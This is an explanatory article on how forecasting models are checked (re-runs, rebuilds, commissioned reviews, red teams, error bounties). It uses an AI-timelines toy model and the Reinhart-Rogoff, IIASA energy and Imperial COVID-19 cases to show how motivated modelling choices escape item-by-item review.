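# Red-teaming, commissioned reviews and independent rebuilding of forecasting models

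## Forecasting models and the ways of checking them

A forecasting model uses equations or rules, and the numbers put into them, to make a quantitative prediction, such as how many people an epidemic will kill, what a railway franchise will earn in its tenth year, or when AI systems will be able to do a programmer's job. Governments, banks and research groups use these models when they must make decisions before the outcome is known. Every model depends on choices that its authors could have made differently, so other people check the work. The checks range from rerunning the code to paying strangers for each mistake they find. They plainly catch some mistakes, but it is much less clear whether they catch motivated choices, which are those a modeller made, or left unexamined, because of the answer they give.

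A model's structure is the form of its equations, including the type of curve, the feedbacks and which variables affect which others. A decision about that form is a structural choice. Parameters are numbers the modeller must supply, such as a growth rate or a threshold, and inputs are the data fed in at the start, such as case counts or test scores. The code, often just a spreadsheet, does the arithmetic. Most readers see only the write-up, which does not always match the rest. For example, it may describe a different equation from the one in the code.

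### A toy model of AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach some stated ability make a convenient example, because a usable model of them fits on one line. The unit comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined an AI model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. They timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks about eight times each, and fitted a curve for each AI model:

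probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. Across models released from 2019 to early 2025, h doubled about every seven months.

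Now suppose that an AI handles one-hour tasks, roughly where the best models stood in March 2025, and that the milestone of interest is a task of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Ten doublings take one hour to 1,024 and an eleventh takes it to 2,048, so the milestone lies about 11 doublings away. The whole model is then:

years to milestone = (doubling time in months ÷ 12) × log₂(milestone ÷ starting horizon)

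A doubling time of four months gives about 3.7 years. Seven months gives about 6.4.

The gap between four and seven months is realistic. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a re-estimate on a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time at 196 days for a trend that starts in 2019, 131 days for one that starts in 2023 and 89 days for one that starts in 2024. With those doubling times, the toy model gives 5.9, 3.9 and 2.7 years. Choosing which period the future will resemble is a judgement call, meaning that the evidence leaves it open and informed people could choose differently. Using later data, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report doubling about every 3.6 months and public models that reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Starting from those figures, the toy model gives a little under two years.

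The choice of milestone is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks the most important work consists of ten-year projects would raise it to 20,000 hours, which adds 3.3 doublings, or between one and two years, to the forecast. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a lower milestone of 167 hours, a working month, partly because new employees start to produce value at about that point.

The starting figure of one hour also depends on whose time is measured. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An AI that can do one hour of contractor work can therefore do about 3 to 12 minutes of maintainer work, which puts the milestone two to four doublings further away. The chosen success rate has a similar effect, since horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than horizons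 at 50%.

The variations so far keep the toy model's assumption that every doubling takes as long as the one before. If each doubling instead takes a tenth less time than the last, starting at seven months, the forecast falls from 6.4 years to four. The successive doubling times (7 months, 6.3, 5.7 and so on) add up to no more than 70 months, so the AI passes every milestone, however high, within six years. This also changes the effect of the other choices. Raising the threshold tenfold, for example, adds about half a year instead of nearly two years.

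| Version of the toy model | Doublings needed | Years, starting at 4 months | Years, starting at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 11.0 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Milestone of 20,000 hours | 14.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Milestone of 167 hours | 7.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Starting horizon of 12 minutes, for a stricter success rate | 13.3 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Each doubling a tenth quicker than the last | 11.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

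This is a sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs to see how far the result moves. Every row is defensible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, gives two reasons for preferring a constant doubling time. An exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and an S-shaped curve is unlikely to be right while growth shows no sign of slowing. This is good evidence about the years already in the data, but the modeller has to judge separately whether the same curve will hold for another 11 doublings.

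### Monte Carlo sampling

Modellers rarely forecast only a single number. In Monte Carlo sampling, the computer draws each parameter at random from a range the modeller has set, runs the model and stores the result. It repeats this thousands of times, and the distribution of the results is the forecast.

Each run of the toy model draws a doubling time between four and seven months, with every value equally likely, and a milestone between 2,000 and 20,000 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. One run might draw five months and 8,000 hours, which gives 5.4 years. Another might draw six and a half months and 3,000 hours, which gives 6.3 years. Over many runs, the median is about 5.8 years, and 80% of runs fall between 4.5 and 7.2 years.

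The sampling covers only the quantities the modeller chose to vary, over the ranges the modeller chose, so it does not capture all the uncertainty. If both ranges stay the same but each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, the median drops to about 3.4 years, which is earlier than any result the first version could produce.

Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times for each of several sources of noise and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for one-month tasks, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warn in the caption that the plot leaves out future changes in the trend and whether results on test tasks carry over to real work. They say these two omissions are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

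Full-scale timeline models leave far more room for choice than the toy model. AI Futures (2025), the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replaced its earlier modelling and pushed back its forecast of fully automated coding by three to five years, in significant part because it now assumed smaller speed-ups to AI research before that point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the new AI Futures model from 33 parameters to eight and adopts deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast for near-total automation of AI research is late 2032. The simpler model is still imprecise, with most of its simulations showing AI efficiency rising by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035.

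### Verification, validation and challenge

Professional model checkers separate several questions that outsiders tend to confuse. Verification means checking whether the code does what its author meant. Suppose the toy model's author types the natural logarithm where the formula needs base two. The spreadsheet then gives 7.6 doublings instead of 11, and a seven-month doubling time produces 4.4 years instead of 6.4. This is a slip, meaning that the model does something its author did not intend. Careful groups make slips too. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published time horizons.

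Validation tests whether a model matches the world, or at least matches it well enough for its intended use. The British civil service emphasises the intended use. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guide to sound analysis, treats validation as a check that the work suits the use its readers will make of it. Older guidance from the defence laboratory Dstl (2014) also judges fitness for purpose, and declines to accredit models for a stated range of purposes. American bank regulators want validation to include an assessment of the model's design and a comparison of its output with actual outcomes.

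One way to make that comparison early is to run a backcast, checking whether a model reproduces past years. Kwa and colleagues took the trend from 2023 to 2025, left out their shortest tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. But such a backcast tests the curve against more of the same sort of data, and the sharper dispute is over whether the test tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they do not. He estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long, at 80% success, as those in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost three years in the slower version of the toy model. The difference between contractors and insiders, which Kwa and colleagues had already measured as a factor of 5 to 18, may explain some of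 that gap but would not obviously explain all of it.

Then there is challenge: were the choices reasonable, and who says so? A model can pass verification, reproduce the past, and still depend on somebody's view that 2,000 hours is the right milestone. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US regulators issued jointly in April 2026, accepts that the developer's judgement shapes a model's design, inputs, assumptions and method. Its remedy is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective experts who have the knowledge to criticise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. (By the letter of that guidance the toy model is not a model at all, since simple spreadsheet arithmetic falls outside the definition. Its judgement calls are there all the same.)

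The two official documents differ on how independent a reviewer must be. The Government Analysis Function always requires someone other than the person who built the analysis to formally check it, even for quick work. The Federal Reserve holds that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on the reviewer's place in the organisation.

### Why outcomes arrive too late

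For models that rely heavily on expert judgement, the Federal Reserve recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes, which helps to show how good the judgement was. A weather forecaster can do this within a day, but users of a forecast about 2032 must wait until then, long after they have acted on it. Even then they get only one outcome, which is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast stated as a probability.

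Checking the early part of the path can distinguish some versions of a model but not others. In the toy model, a year of progress takes the horizon to 8 hours if the doubling time is four months and to 3.3 hours if it is seven, and decent measurements could probably tell those apart. But if the doubling time starts at seven months and progress speeds up by a tenth with each doubling, the horizon after a year is about 3.4 hours. No existing test could separate 3.3 from 3.4, yet the two versions' dates for the 2,000-hour milestone differ by more than two years. No amount of early data can show whether 2,000 hours was the right milestone.

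Short-range forecasts can also be hard to score, because their apparent accuracy can change within months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited in March the predictions she had made that January. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. A new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative, while noting that the 95% interval around that estimate ran from about 5 to 66 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues' figure of up to 27 hours was close to her January median, although the comparison is loose because their figure comes from different tasks.

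For anything further out, then, scrutiny of the model has to stand in for scrutiny of the result.

### The arrangements

The simplest check is a re-run, in which someone runs the author's code on the author's inputs and compares the output with the published result. In a rebuild, the checker writes the model again from its published description, without using the original code. A re-run of the toy model with the wrong logarithm gives the same 4.4 years that the author published. A rebuild gives 6.4 years, and the author and the checker then have to explain the difference.

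A commissioned review is a critique that the model's author, funder or user requests and usually pays for. Reviewers may get only the draft report or the code as well, and they often get a list of questions to answer. A red team has the narrower task of attacking the work, whatever its members believe about it.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who already disagree work together under rules they set before anyone knows the result, including what evidence would count for each side. They may end by publishing what they still dispute. In an error bounty, a sponsor promises a reward to anyone who finds a mistake that meets stated terms. How much of a model the bounty checks depends largely on whether those terms cover unreasonable assumptions or only wrong formulas.

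Standing quality assurance makes checking a routine part of an organisation's work. In the Government Analysis Function's scheme, a commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst builds and tests it, a separate assurer reviews it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. Departments can also buy a review from a university or a contractor as part of this process. Some readers also write uninvited critiques, using whatever the author has published.

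The table gives the usual case for each. Actual examples vary, most of all in who pays.

| Arrangement | Who does it | What they are given | Who pays | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Another researcher, or a journal's checker | The author's code and inputs | The checker's employer or the journal | The checker, against the published figures |
| Rebuild | Another modelling team | The published description and public data | The team's own funder | The team; the author may dispute it |
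| Commissioned review | Experts whom the client picks | A draft, sometimes the code, often set questions | The author, funder or user | The client, and readers if the review is public |
| Red team | People with orders to attack | Whatever access the owner allows | The organisation that owns or relies on the work | That organisation's leaders |
| Adversarial collaboration | People who disagree | Shared evidence and jointly written rules | A funder, or each side for itself | The test they agreed on, sometimes with a neutral referee |
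| Error bounty | Anyone who meets the terms | The published work and the terms | The sponsor, usually only for valid finds | A judge whom the terms name, often the sponsor |
| Standing quality assurance | An assurer separate from the analyst | The model, its documents and its records of assumptions | The organisation itself | An approver inside the organisation |
| Uninvited critique | Any reader | Whatever is public | Usually nobody | Other readers |

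## Telling a mistake from a motivated choice

A checker working under any of these arrangements may find a wrong formula or a choice they would have made differently. Authors usually thank the checker for pointing out a wrong formula, but argue when the checker questions a choice.

If a reviewer points out a slip in the toy model, such as its use of the natural logarithm, the modeller will correct it without changing any opinion about the world. The doubling time is a judgement call. If the reviewer points out that seven months was also available, a modeller who used four can reasonably answer that the recent trend is the better guide.

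A judgement call is also a motivated choice if the same person would have chosen differently, or taken a second look, had the result come out the other way. The author may be unaware of this. The term describes how a choice came about, so nobody can tell from inspecting the model whether a choice was motivated. Two authors may both choose four months and produce identical spreadsheets, even though only one of them made a motivated choice.

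### Why item-by-item checking might miss it

The argument that ordinary checks miss motivated choices goes like this:

1. A motivated choice can be free of slips.
2. Taken singly, it is defensible.
3. A checker who goes through the model item by item will therefore pass it.
4. It shows only when somebody computes the alternatives, or counts which way many such choices lean.

Suppose two people build the toy model, and one would like an early date and the other a late one. The first picks a four-month doubling time, a milestone of 167 hours and doublings that each take a tenth less time than the last, and gets 1.8 years. The second picks a seven-month doubling time, a milestone of 20,000 hours and a stricter success rate that puts the starting horizon at 12 minutes, and gets 9.7 years. Both spreadsheets work as intended.

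It is less certain that a motivated choice will be defensible. Some are plainly bad, and an ordinary reviewer will catch them. But an author has reason to prefer a choice that sounds respectable, because it is easier to publish and to believe in. The motivated choices that get published are therefore probably mostly defensible.

A checker who goes item by item, asking whether a reasonable person could have made each choice, will pass every entry in both spreadsheets. Asking whether each choice is the best one is more demanding, but it replaces the author's judgement with that of a checker who also has preferences.

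The word "only" in the last premise is too strong. An author may apply a rule to some cases and not to similar ones, which a careful reader can notice without computing anything, and old drafts sometimes survive as evidence. Counting how many judgement calls favour a conclusion is also hard to interpret, because the calls are rarely independent. If ten calls were independent and equally likely to lean either way, nine or more would favour a given conclusion about one time in a hundred. But someone who honestly expects fast progress has the same reason to choose a short doubling time as to assume acceleration, so a lopsided count is weak evidence about motive. It is still a good reason to compute the alternatives.

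### Slips can lean too

The main objection is that the argument separates slips from motives too sharply. People check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. A modeller might make ten slips, five that help the expected result and five that spoil it, then find four of those that spoil it but only one of those that help. Four of the five remaining slips would favour the expected result, although all of them were accidents.

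Psychology offers evidence on this because its papers report enough detail for outsiders to recompute the statistics. Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, found that in around 15% of articles, at least one result changed from statistically significant to insignificant, or the reverse, when recalculated. These errors often matched the researchers' expectations.

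Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) did this on a much larger scale in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. Their software took over 250,000 p-values, which researchers use to decide whether a result is significant, and recomputed each from other numbers printed beside it. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that did not match, and one in eight had a gross mismatch that might have changed the conclusion. Gross mismatches were more common among results reported as significant.

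Published errors seem to produce significant findings more often than they hide them, but the cause is unclear. Authors may check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. The same pattern would appear if authors checked everything evenly and journals preferred significant findings, because editors would publish papers whose errors had produced a finding and reject those whose errors had hidden one.

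If motivated choices and slips went together, a checker could use slips as a warning sign. Bakker and Wicherts (2014) tested something close to this in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*. Removing outliers, meaning extreme data points, is a judgement call that researchers can abuse to get a significant result. Bakker and Wicherts compared 92 articles that had removed outliers with 61 that reported removing none, and found no significant difference in the prevalence of reporting errors. This result doesn't support treating a lack of errors as evidence that the choices were sound, though a sample of that size could miss a modest difference, and some of the 61 may have dropped outliers without saying so.

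The objection does change the argument in one respect. Finding and correcting mistakes can also remove some bias, at least where the author stopped looking for them too early. The decision to stop was a judgement call that leaves no trace in the finished model.

### Debt and growth

The best-known spreadsheet error in economics is in *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They sorted the years of 20 advanced economies into four groups by public debt and averaged economic growth in each group. For 1946 to 2009, they got 4.1% a year where debt was lowest, 2.8% in both middle groups, and −0.1% where debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians used these historical averages to argue about the future. The budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013 cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

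Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's figures from the data the pair had posted online, which did not specify the exact years and methods used. They asked for the working spreadsheet, received it in April 2013, and calculated average growth of 2.2% for the high-debt group.

A formula in the spreadsheet stopped at row 44 when it should have run to row 49, and so dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. That is the slip. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out the first postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and their paper did not mention it. Finally, they averaged by country, so each country counted once however many years it had spent above 90%. Herndon and colleagues instead gave every year equal weight. They also worked out what each departure from their own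 method did, alone and in combination:

| Departures from the recalculated version | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet slip | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Slip and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Slip and country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error for New Zealand | −0.1% |

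The slip, the excluded years and the weighting each have a small effect of 0.3 points when tested alone, but together they take off 2.2 points. How much each contributes depends on the order in which they are introduced. Averaged over every possible order, the slip accounts for about 0.3 points, the excluded years for 0.9 and the weighting for 1.0.

New Zealand accounts for most of the interaction. Its economy grew by 7.7%, 11.9% and 10.8% in three of the four excluded years and shrank by 9.9% in the fourth. Without those years, its only remaining year above 90% is 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. With each country weighted equally, that one year makes up a seventh of the published average, as much as 19 years of British data.

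Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the slip immediately, writing "Full stop" in the reply quoted in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*. They conceded nothing on the other two points. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Responding to Our Critics*, describe archival research as "constant judgments at every step". Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, defends country weighting as normal in international finance. He says it stops one country's peculiarities from dominating and accounts for the similarity between successive years in the same country. Herndon and colleagues accept that this similarity could justify giving 19 British years less than 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year, but they object that Reinhart and Rogoff never made the case.

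The Daily Beast's *Rogoff and Reinhart Respond* reports their explanation that the data for the missing years had only just arrived and still needed cleaning. Its writer found this convincing because Reinhart and Rogoff later published work that used the data. Rogoff adds that the New Zealand figures in a standard source probably contained a transcription error. These are respectable reasons, but Reinhart and Rogoff kept the American data for 1946 to 1949, and the US economy shrank in three of those four years. Leaving those years out too would have raised the published average by about 0.3 points, as much as fixing the spreadsheet error.

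Rogoff also says that most of the difference comes from the weighting. Changing only the weighting does have the largest effect, raising the growth figure from 0.0% to 1.7%, but restoring only the excluded years raises it to 1.4%. Either change would have removed the dramatic result, while correcting only the slip raises growth to 0.3%.

His stronger complaint is that the critics' headline used the most extreme of the 2010 paper's four estimates of growth at high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff say that they always preferred the median, which showed a smaller effect. The complaint is fair as a matter of emphasis, but their own correction, which restored the missing data and kept their country weighting, cut the drop in median growth at the 90% debt threshold from 1.3 percentage points to 0.4.

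Counting how many errors and choices favored Reinhart and Rogoff's case is weaker evidence of motive than it first appears. The spreadsheet slip, the copying error, the exclusions and the weighting all lowered the growth figure for high debt. If each were equally likely to raise or lower it, all four would lower it one time in 16. But Reinhart and Rogoff also deliberately left out Spain in the 1960s, when debt was low and growth was above 6%, and including it would have helped their case. Counting Spain, at least four of the five favored their case, which would happen by chance almost one time in five. Rogoff denies any political motive, and this calculation can't show whether he had one.

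### The IIASA energy scenarios

Motives are harder still to establish when more than 140 scientists worked on the project. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an East-West research centre near Vienna, spent seven years and about $6.5 million on *Energy in a Finite World* (1981). The study's main product was two scenarios, High and Low, for the world's energy supply from 1980 to 2030. In both, nuclear power supplied close to 23% of the world's energy by 2030, and the programme's leader, Wolf Häfele, presented this as a robust conclusion.

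The scenarios relied on three computer models. The first projected demand. The second, MESSAGE, found the cheapest supply that met the demand within set limits, and the third estimated the investment required. A widely published diagram showed information passing among the three until their results were consistent.

Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study these models. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) tried to reproduce their outputs from their inputs with a hand calculator. For electricity, he ranked the sources by assumed cost per kilowatt-year: hydroelectric power at $85, conventional nuclear reactors at $136, fast breeder reactors (which produce more fuel than they use) at $143, and coal at a little over $150. He used as much of the cheapest source as its ceiling allowed, then moved to the next, until he had met the projected demand. For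 coal and gas, he just plotted the ceilings.

His sketches matched the published scenarios almost exactly. In the region that included Western Europe and Japan, for example, the assumed ceiling on coal mining rose from 550 gigawatt-years per year in 1980 to 1,000 in 2015, and the model's output rose along the same line. The sketch for electricity in the High scenario matched the computer's results until 2010 and diverged slightly afterwards. According to the report itself, the link that would close the loop, from investment back to economic growth and demand, existed only "in theory".

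Keepin then examined which assumptions the nuclear result depended on. In the model, cheap uranium in that region ran out in 2005, which raised the cost of conventional nuclear power by $10 and left the breeder 2% cheaper. Because MESSAGE always selected the cheapest option, that 2% was enough to make it build breeders as fast as the limits allowed. In the Low scenario for Latin America, the modellers had classed 1.6% of the available uranium as cheap. Raising that share to 8.7% eliminated the breeder. For North America, Keepin calculated that raising the cost of nuclear power by 16% and the coal limit by 7% would cut the nuclear share of electricity in 2030 from 77% to zero.

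The IIASA team had published a sensitivity analysis that doubled the cost of all electricity at once and found that demand fell by only 8%. Doubling every cost left the power stations in the same order of cost, and that order determined which ones the model built.

Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, accused Keepin of a "colossal" misunderstanding. They wrote that they had used the models to keep a mass of assumptions consistent, never to forecast, and that everyone knew this kind of model flips between options on small cost differences. They argued that years of research on resources and limits had produced the inputs, so it was no surprise that Keepin could then get the answer on a calculator. They also called the informal judgements between model runs "a virtue, not a vice".

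Häfele and Rogner also reran MESSAGE with Keepin's changes. Nuclear generation in North America in 2030 fell from about 491 gigawatt-years to 160 but did not vanish. The discrepancy came from Keepin's figure of 7% for the extra coal, which he had measured against the total the limits allowed over all 50 years. By 2030, his annual limit was almost 40% higher than the original. When Häfele and Rogner used that limit, 17 gigawatt-years of nuclear power remained.

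So the critic had described his own test in a way that made his conclusion look stronger, and only a hostile reader noticed. But the rerun also supports his main point, because a 16% rise in one cost and a slightly higher coal limit removed two thirds of the nuclear power. A 16% error was plausible, since Keepin cites international figures showing that by 1982 the real costs of nuclear and coal power had both more than doubled from the values in the model.

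Fundamentally, the two sides disagree about the status of the inputs. If they were research findings, the models could reasonably pass them through to the results. Keepin points out that the report itself calls some of them "guesstimates" and gives little explanation of how they were reached. Häfele and Rogner answer that the breeder's advantage had a solid basis, since conventional reactors would run short of uranium by about 2020 or 2030. That view was a judgement call, though perhaps a sensible one in 1981. Readers who took the nuclear share for the product of a large computer model could not see how much depended on that judgement.

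Keepin's journal article, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), kept both main findings. He also made the case in *Nature* that year with Brian Wynne, who studied how the institute had come to present its work as it did. Schrattenholzer noted in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* (1992) that recent articles were still using the scenarios as a negative example.

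Neither side proved anything about motive. Häfele and Rogner suggested that the real issue was the old quarrel between large-scale and small-scale energy, and Keepin said that he took no position on nuclear power. Occasionally there is proof that a result was tuned. Keepin mentions a 1966 study that found breeders clearly cheaper than conventional reactors and helped to justify spending 96 million Deutschmarks on prototypes. An investigation published in 1981, 15 years later, found that the study's authors had adjusted some inputs to favour that conclusion.

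### Signs that a check exposes or polishes

A review exposes a choice when it shows readers that the choice drives the result, that the modellers could have chosen differently, and in which direction the choice shifts the result. A review that corrects slips and improves the write-up but leaves such choices hidden only polishes the work. Readers can usually tell from published documents which of these a review has done, without knowing anyone's intentions.

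1. Did the checker publish the result under a different choice? A list of corrected formulas tells readers nothing about the weighting of countries.
2. Could the test have changed the conclusion? Doubling every electricity cost could not have altered the order in which IIASA's model chose its power stations.
3. Did the checker change several choices together? For debt and growth, three effects of 0.3 points turned into one of 2.2.
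4. Did the author treat similar cases alike? If not, the checker should apply the rule evenly and report the new figure, as one can do for the American postwar years.
5. Does the list of choices include those that cut against the suspected lean? Leaving Spain off the list makes the case against Reinhart and Rogoff look stronger than it is.
6. Did awkward test results reach the final report? In 1975 IIASA researchers working on an early version of the supply model had found that changes in cost could move one technology's share of energy supply anywhere from zero to over 70%. Keepin found no mention of this in the later documentation.

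## Running the same code again: the Imperial College COVID-19 model

In the spring of 2020, critics in Britain wanted access to the unpublished code of CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London that had helped persuade the government to impose a lockdown. Herndon and colleagues could not explain Reinhart and Rogoff's averages without the spreadsheet, and CovidSim was a much larger program. Within a year, outsiders had run a released version, rewritten parts of it and varied its inputs thousands of times.

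If a re-run matches the published figures, they came from that code and those inputs, though either could still be wrong. Re-coding, unlike a rebuild, means writing new software while consulting the author's code, usually to make it faster or easier to read. Logical errors tend to survive re-coding because the programmers are trying to reproduce the same output. Re-fitting keeps the model but resets its parameters using newer data, which tests whether the model can match events with some set of parameter values.

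### What Report 9 projected

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published their projections in *Report 9* on 16 March 2020. They had adapted a simulation designed to plan for pandemic influenza. It contains a simulated person for every resident, with ages and households that follow the census. Each person has a home and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. Infected people can infect others in those places or in random encounters, which are more likely over short distances.

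Two inputs largely determine how many deaths the model predicts if nobody takes precautions. One is R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Ferguson and colleagues set it at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. The other is the share of infected people who die, which they put at 0.9%. With these inputs, the simulation predicted that 81% of the population would catch the virus and 510,000 people would die in Great Britain.

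A calculator gives nearly the same answer. In the simplest epidemic theory, which ignores households and geography, the share of people eventually infected, z, satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

For an R0 of 2.4, z is 0.88. Multiplying a population of 65 million by 0.88 and then by 0.9% gives about 515,000 deaths. This is close to the most famous number in *Report 9*, partly by luck, but the match shows that the number hardly depended on the quality of the code. It depended heavily on the death rate, for which *Report 9* gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4%. Scaling the report's total by that range gives about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths.

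The policy comparisons did need the simulation. They covered mitigation, which slows the epidemic while immunity builds up, and suppression, which pushes the number of people each case infects below one and keeps it there until a vaccine arrives. The best mitigation package isolated cases, quarantined their households and kept people over 70 away from others. It halved projected deaths to about 250,000 but needed at least eight times the available intensive care beds. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They did not model the full lockdown that followed.

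They published suppression results for four values of R0. In the runs below, general social distancing and any school closures start when intensive care units record 60 new cases in a week and stop when the figure falls to 15. Case isolation and household quarantine continue throughout.

| R0 | Deaths, no measures | Deaths, all measures | Peak intensive care beds, schools open | Peak intensive care beds, all measures |
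|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 5,600 | 3,300 | 920 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 6,900 | 7,600 | 1,100 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 8,700 | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 1,400 |

Britain could provide at most about 5,000 such beds. With schools open, it could stay within that limit at an R0 of 2.0 but not at 2.2. The case for closing schools therefore depended on a small difference in one input, within the range the authors had tested. A careful reader could find this in the tables, but the text mentions only a risk of exceeding capacity.

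### Complaints about the code

*Better software, better COVID-19 research* (2020), a post from EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, includes tweets in which Ferguson explained the delay in publishing the code. He said he had written "thousands of lines of undocumented C" more than 13 years earlier to model influenza, and that Microsoft and GitHub were helping to rework it. Imperial released the reworked version in April.

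Software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, collected the complaints for Communications of the ACM. The code had few comments and contained hidden assumptions, and the original was reportedly a single file of 15,000 lines. Critics considered the worst problem to be that the program could produce different results from the same seed. Others asked for a proper set of tests. Ferguson answered that more careful engineering would have delayed the report.

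The complaint that sounds most damaging is that the program could give different results from the same seed. A simulation like this uses random numbers to decide who infects whom, and the seed fixes their sequence, so the same seed and inputs should produce the same epidemic. The original program split the work of assigning people to schools and workplaces among several processor threads, and the result could depend on the threads' timing, which was in effect like changing the seed. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) found that different seeds changed total deaths by around 5% and shifted the peak by about five days.

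*Report 9* used one run per scenario, so a gap of a few per cent between two policies could have been noise, but the gap between 510,000 and 250,000 deaths was too large to be noise. The fault did make the program harder to debug, because a programmer who changed a line and saw different output could not be sure the change had caused it.

The lack of tests was more worrying. A test checks one piece of a program against a known answer, and without tests a mistake can go unnoticed for years. John Carmack, a video-game programmer who helped clean up the code, wrote that the bugs were "generally in paths that weren't enabled or hit". His comment appears in Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, and Imperial had an obvious interest in printing it. But the cleaned-up code also gave results close to the published ones, so the bugs the engineers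 fixed can't have mattered much.

The code's age affected the results mainly through the model's structure, which better comments in the code would not have changed. Simulated pupils had twice as many contacts in school as people had elsewhere, which reproduced how often children caught influenza in past pandemics. The model also had no care homes, where many of the deaths later occurred.

### The certificate

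Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, had co-founded CODECHECK, a project to re-run the code behind scientific papers. The project published his certificate for *Report 9* on 29 May 2020 (CODECHECK, 2020). Eglen ran the released code, then used two of Ferguson's scripts to condense the output into two summary files. These were identical to the files Ferguson had produced with the same code. The numbers differed slightly from those in the tables printed in March, mostly by less than 5%.

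Imperial College London lists three reasons for the difference. The program's output no longer varied with the timing of its threads, the population data came from a slightly different source, and each figure was now an average of ten runs. The University of Cambridge added that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology.

He had also not tested the program that produced *Report 9*, as a reader pointed out in the online responses to *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. Imperial had released the original code in July 2020 after a freedom of information request. According to the code's instructions, reproducing the report exactly required a 32-core Windows machine and a licence for the population data.

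Computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań closed most of this gap in February 2021 by running the original program in Microsoft's Azure cloud and reproducing the published results exactly. Their attempts on a Linux machine failed, but the Azure results confirmed that the figures in *Report 9* had come from Imperial's code.

### School closures and the reproduction number

Rice and colleagues, physicists at Edinburgh, re-ran the released code to explain an odd result in *Report 9*. The best mitigation package cut projected deaths by 49%, but adding school and university closures to it shrank the reduction to about 30%. Against a baseline of 510,000 deaths, the closures added about 100,000 deaths.

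Rice and colleagues got the same result and traced how it arose. In the model, closing schools held back the first wave, so fewer young people became immune. When schools reopened, infections spread among the young, and when people over 70 stopped distancing, a later and deadlier wave reached them. Critics had suggested that children kept at home would infect their relatives instead, but when Rice and colleagues raised infection rates at home to an extreme level, it made little difference.

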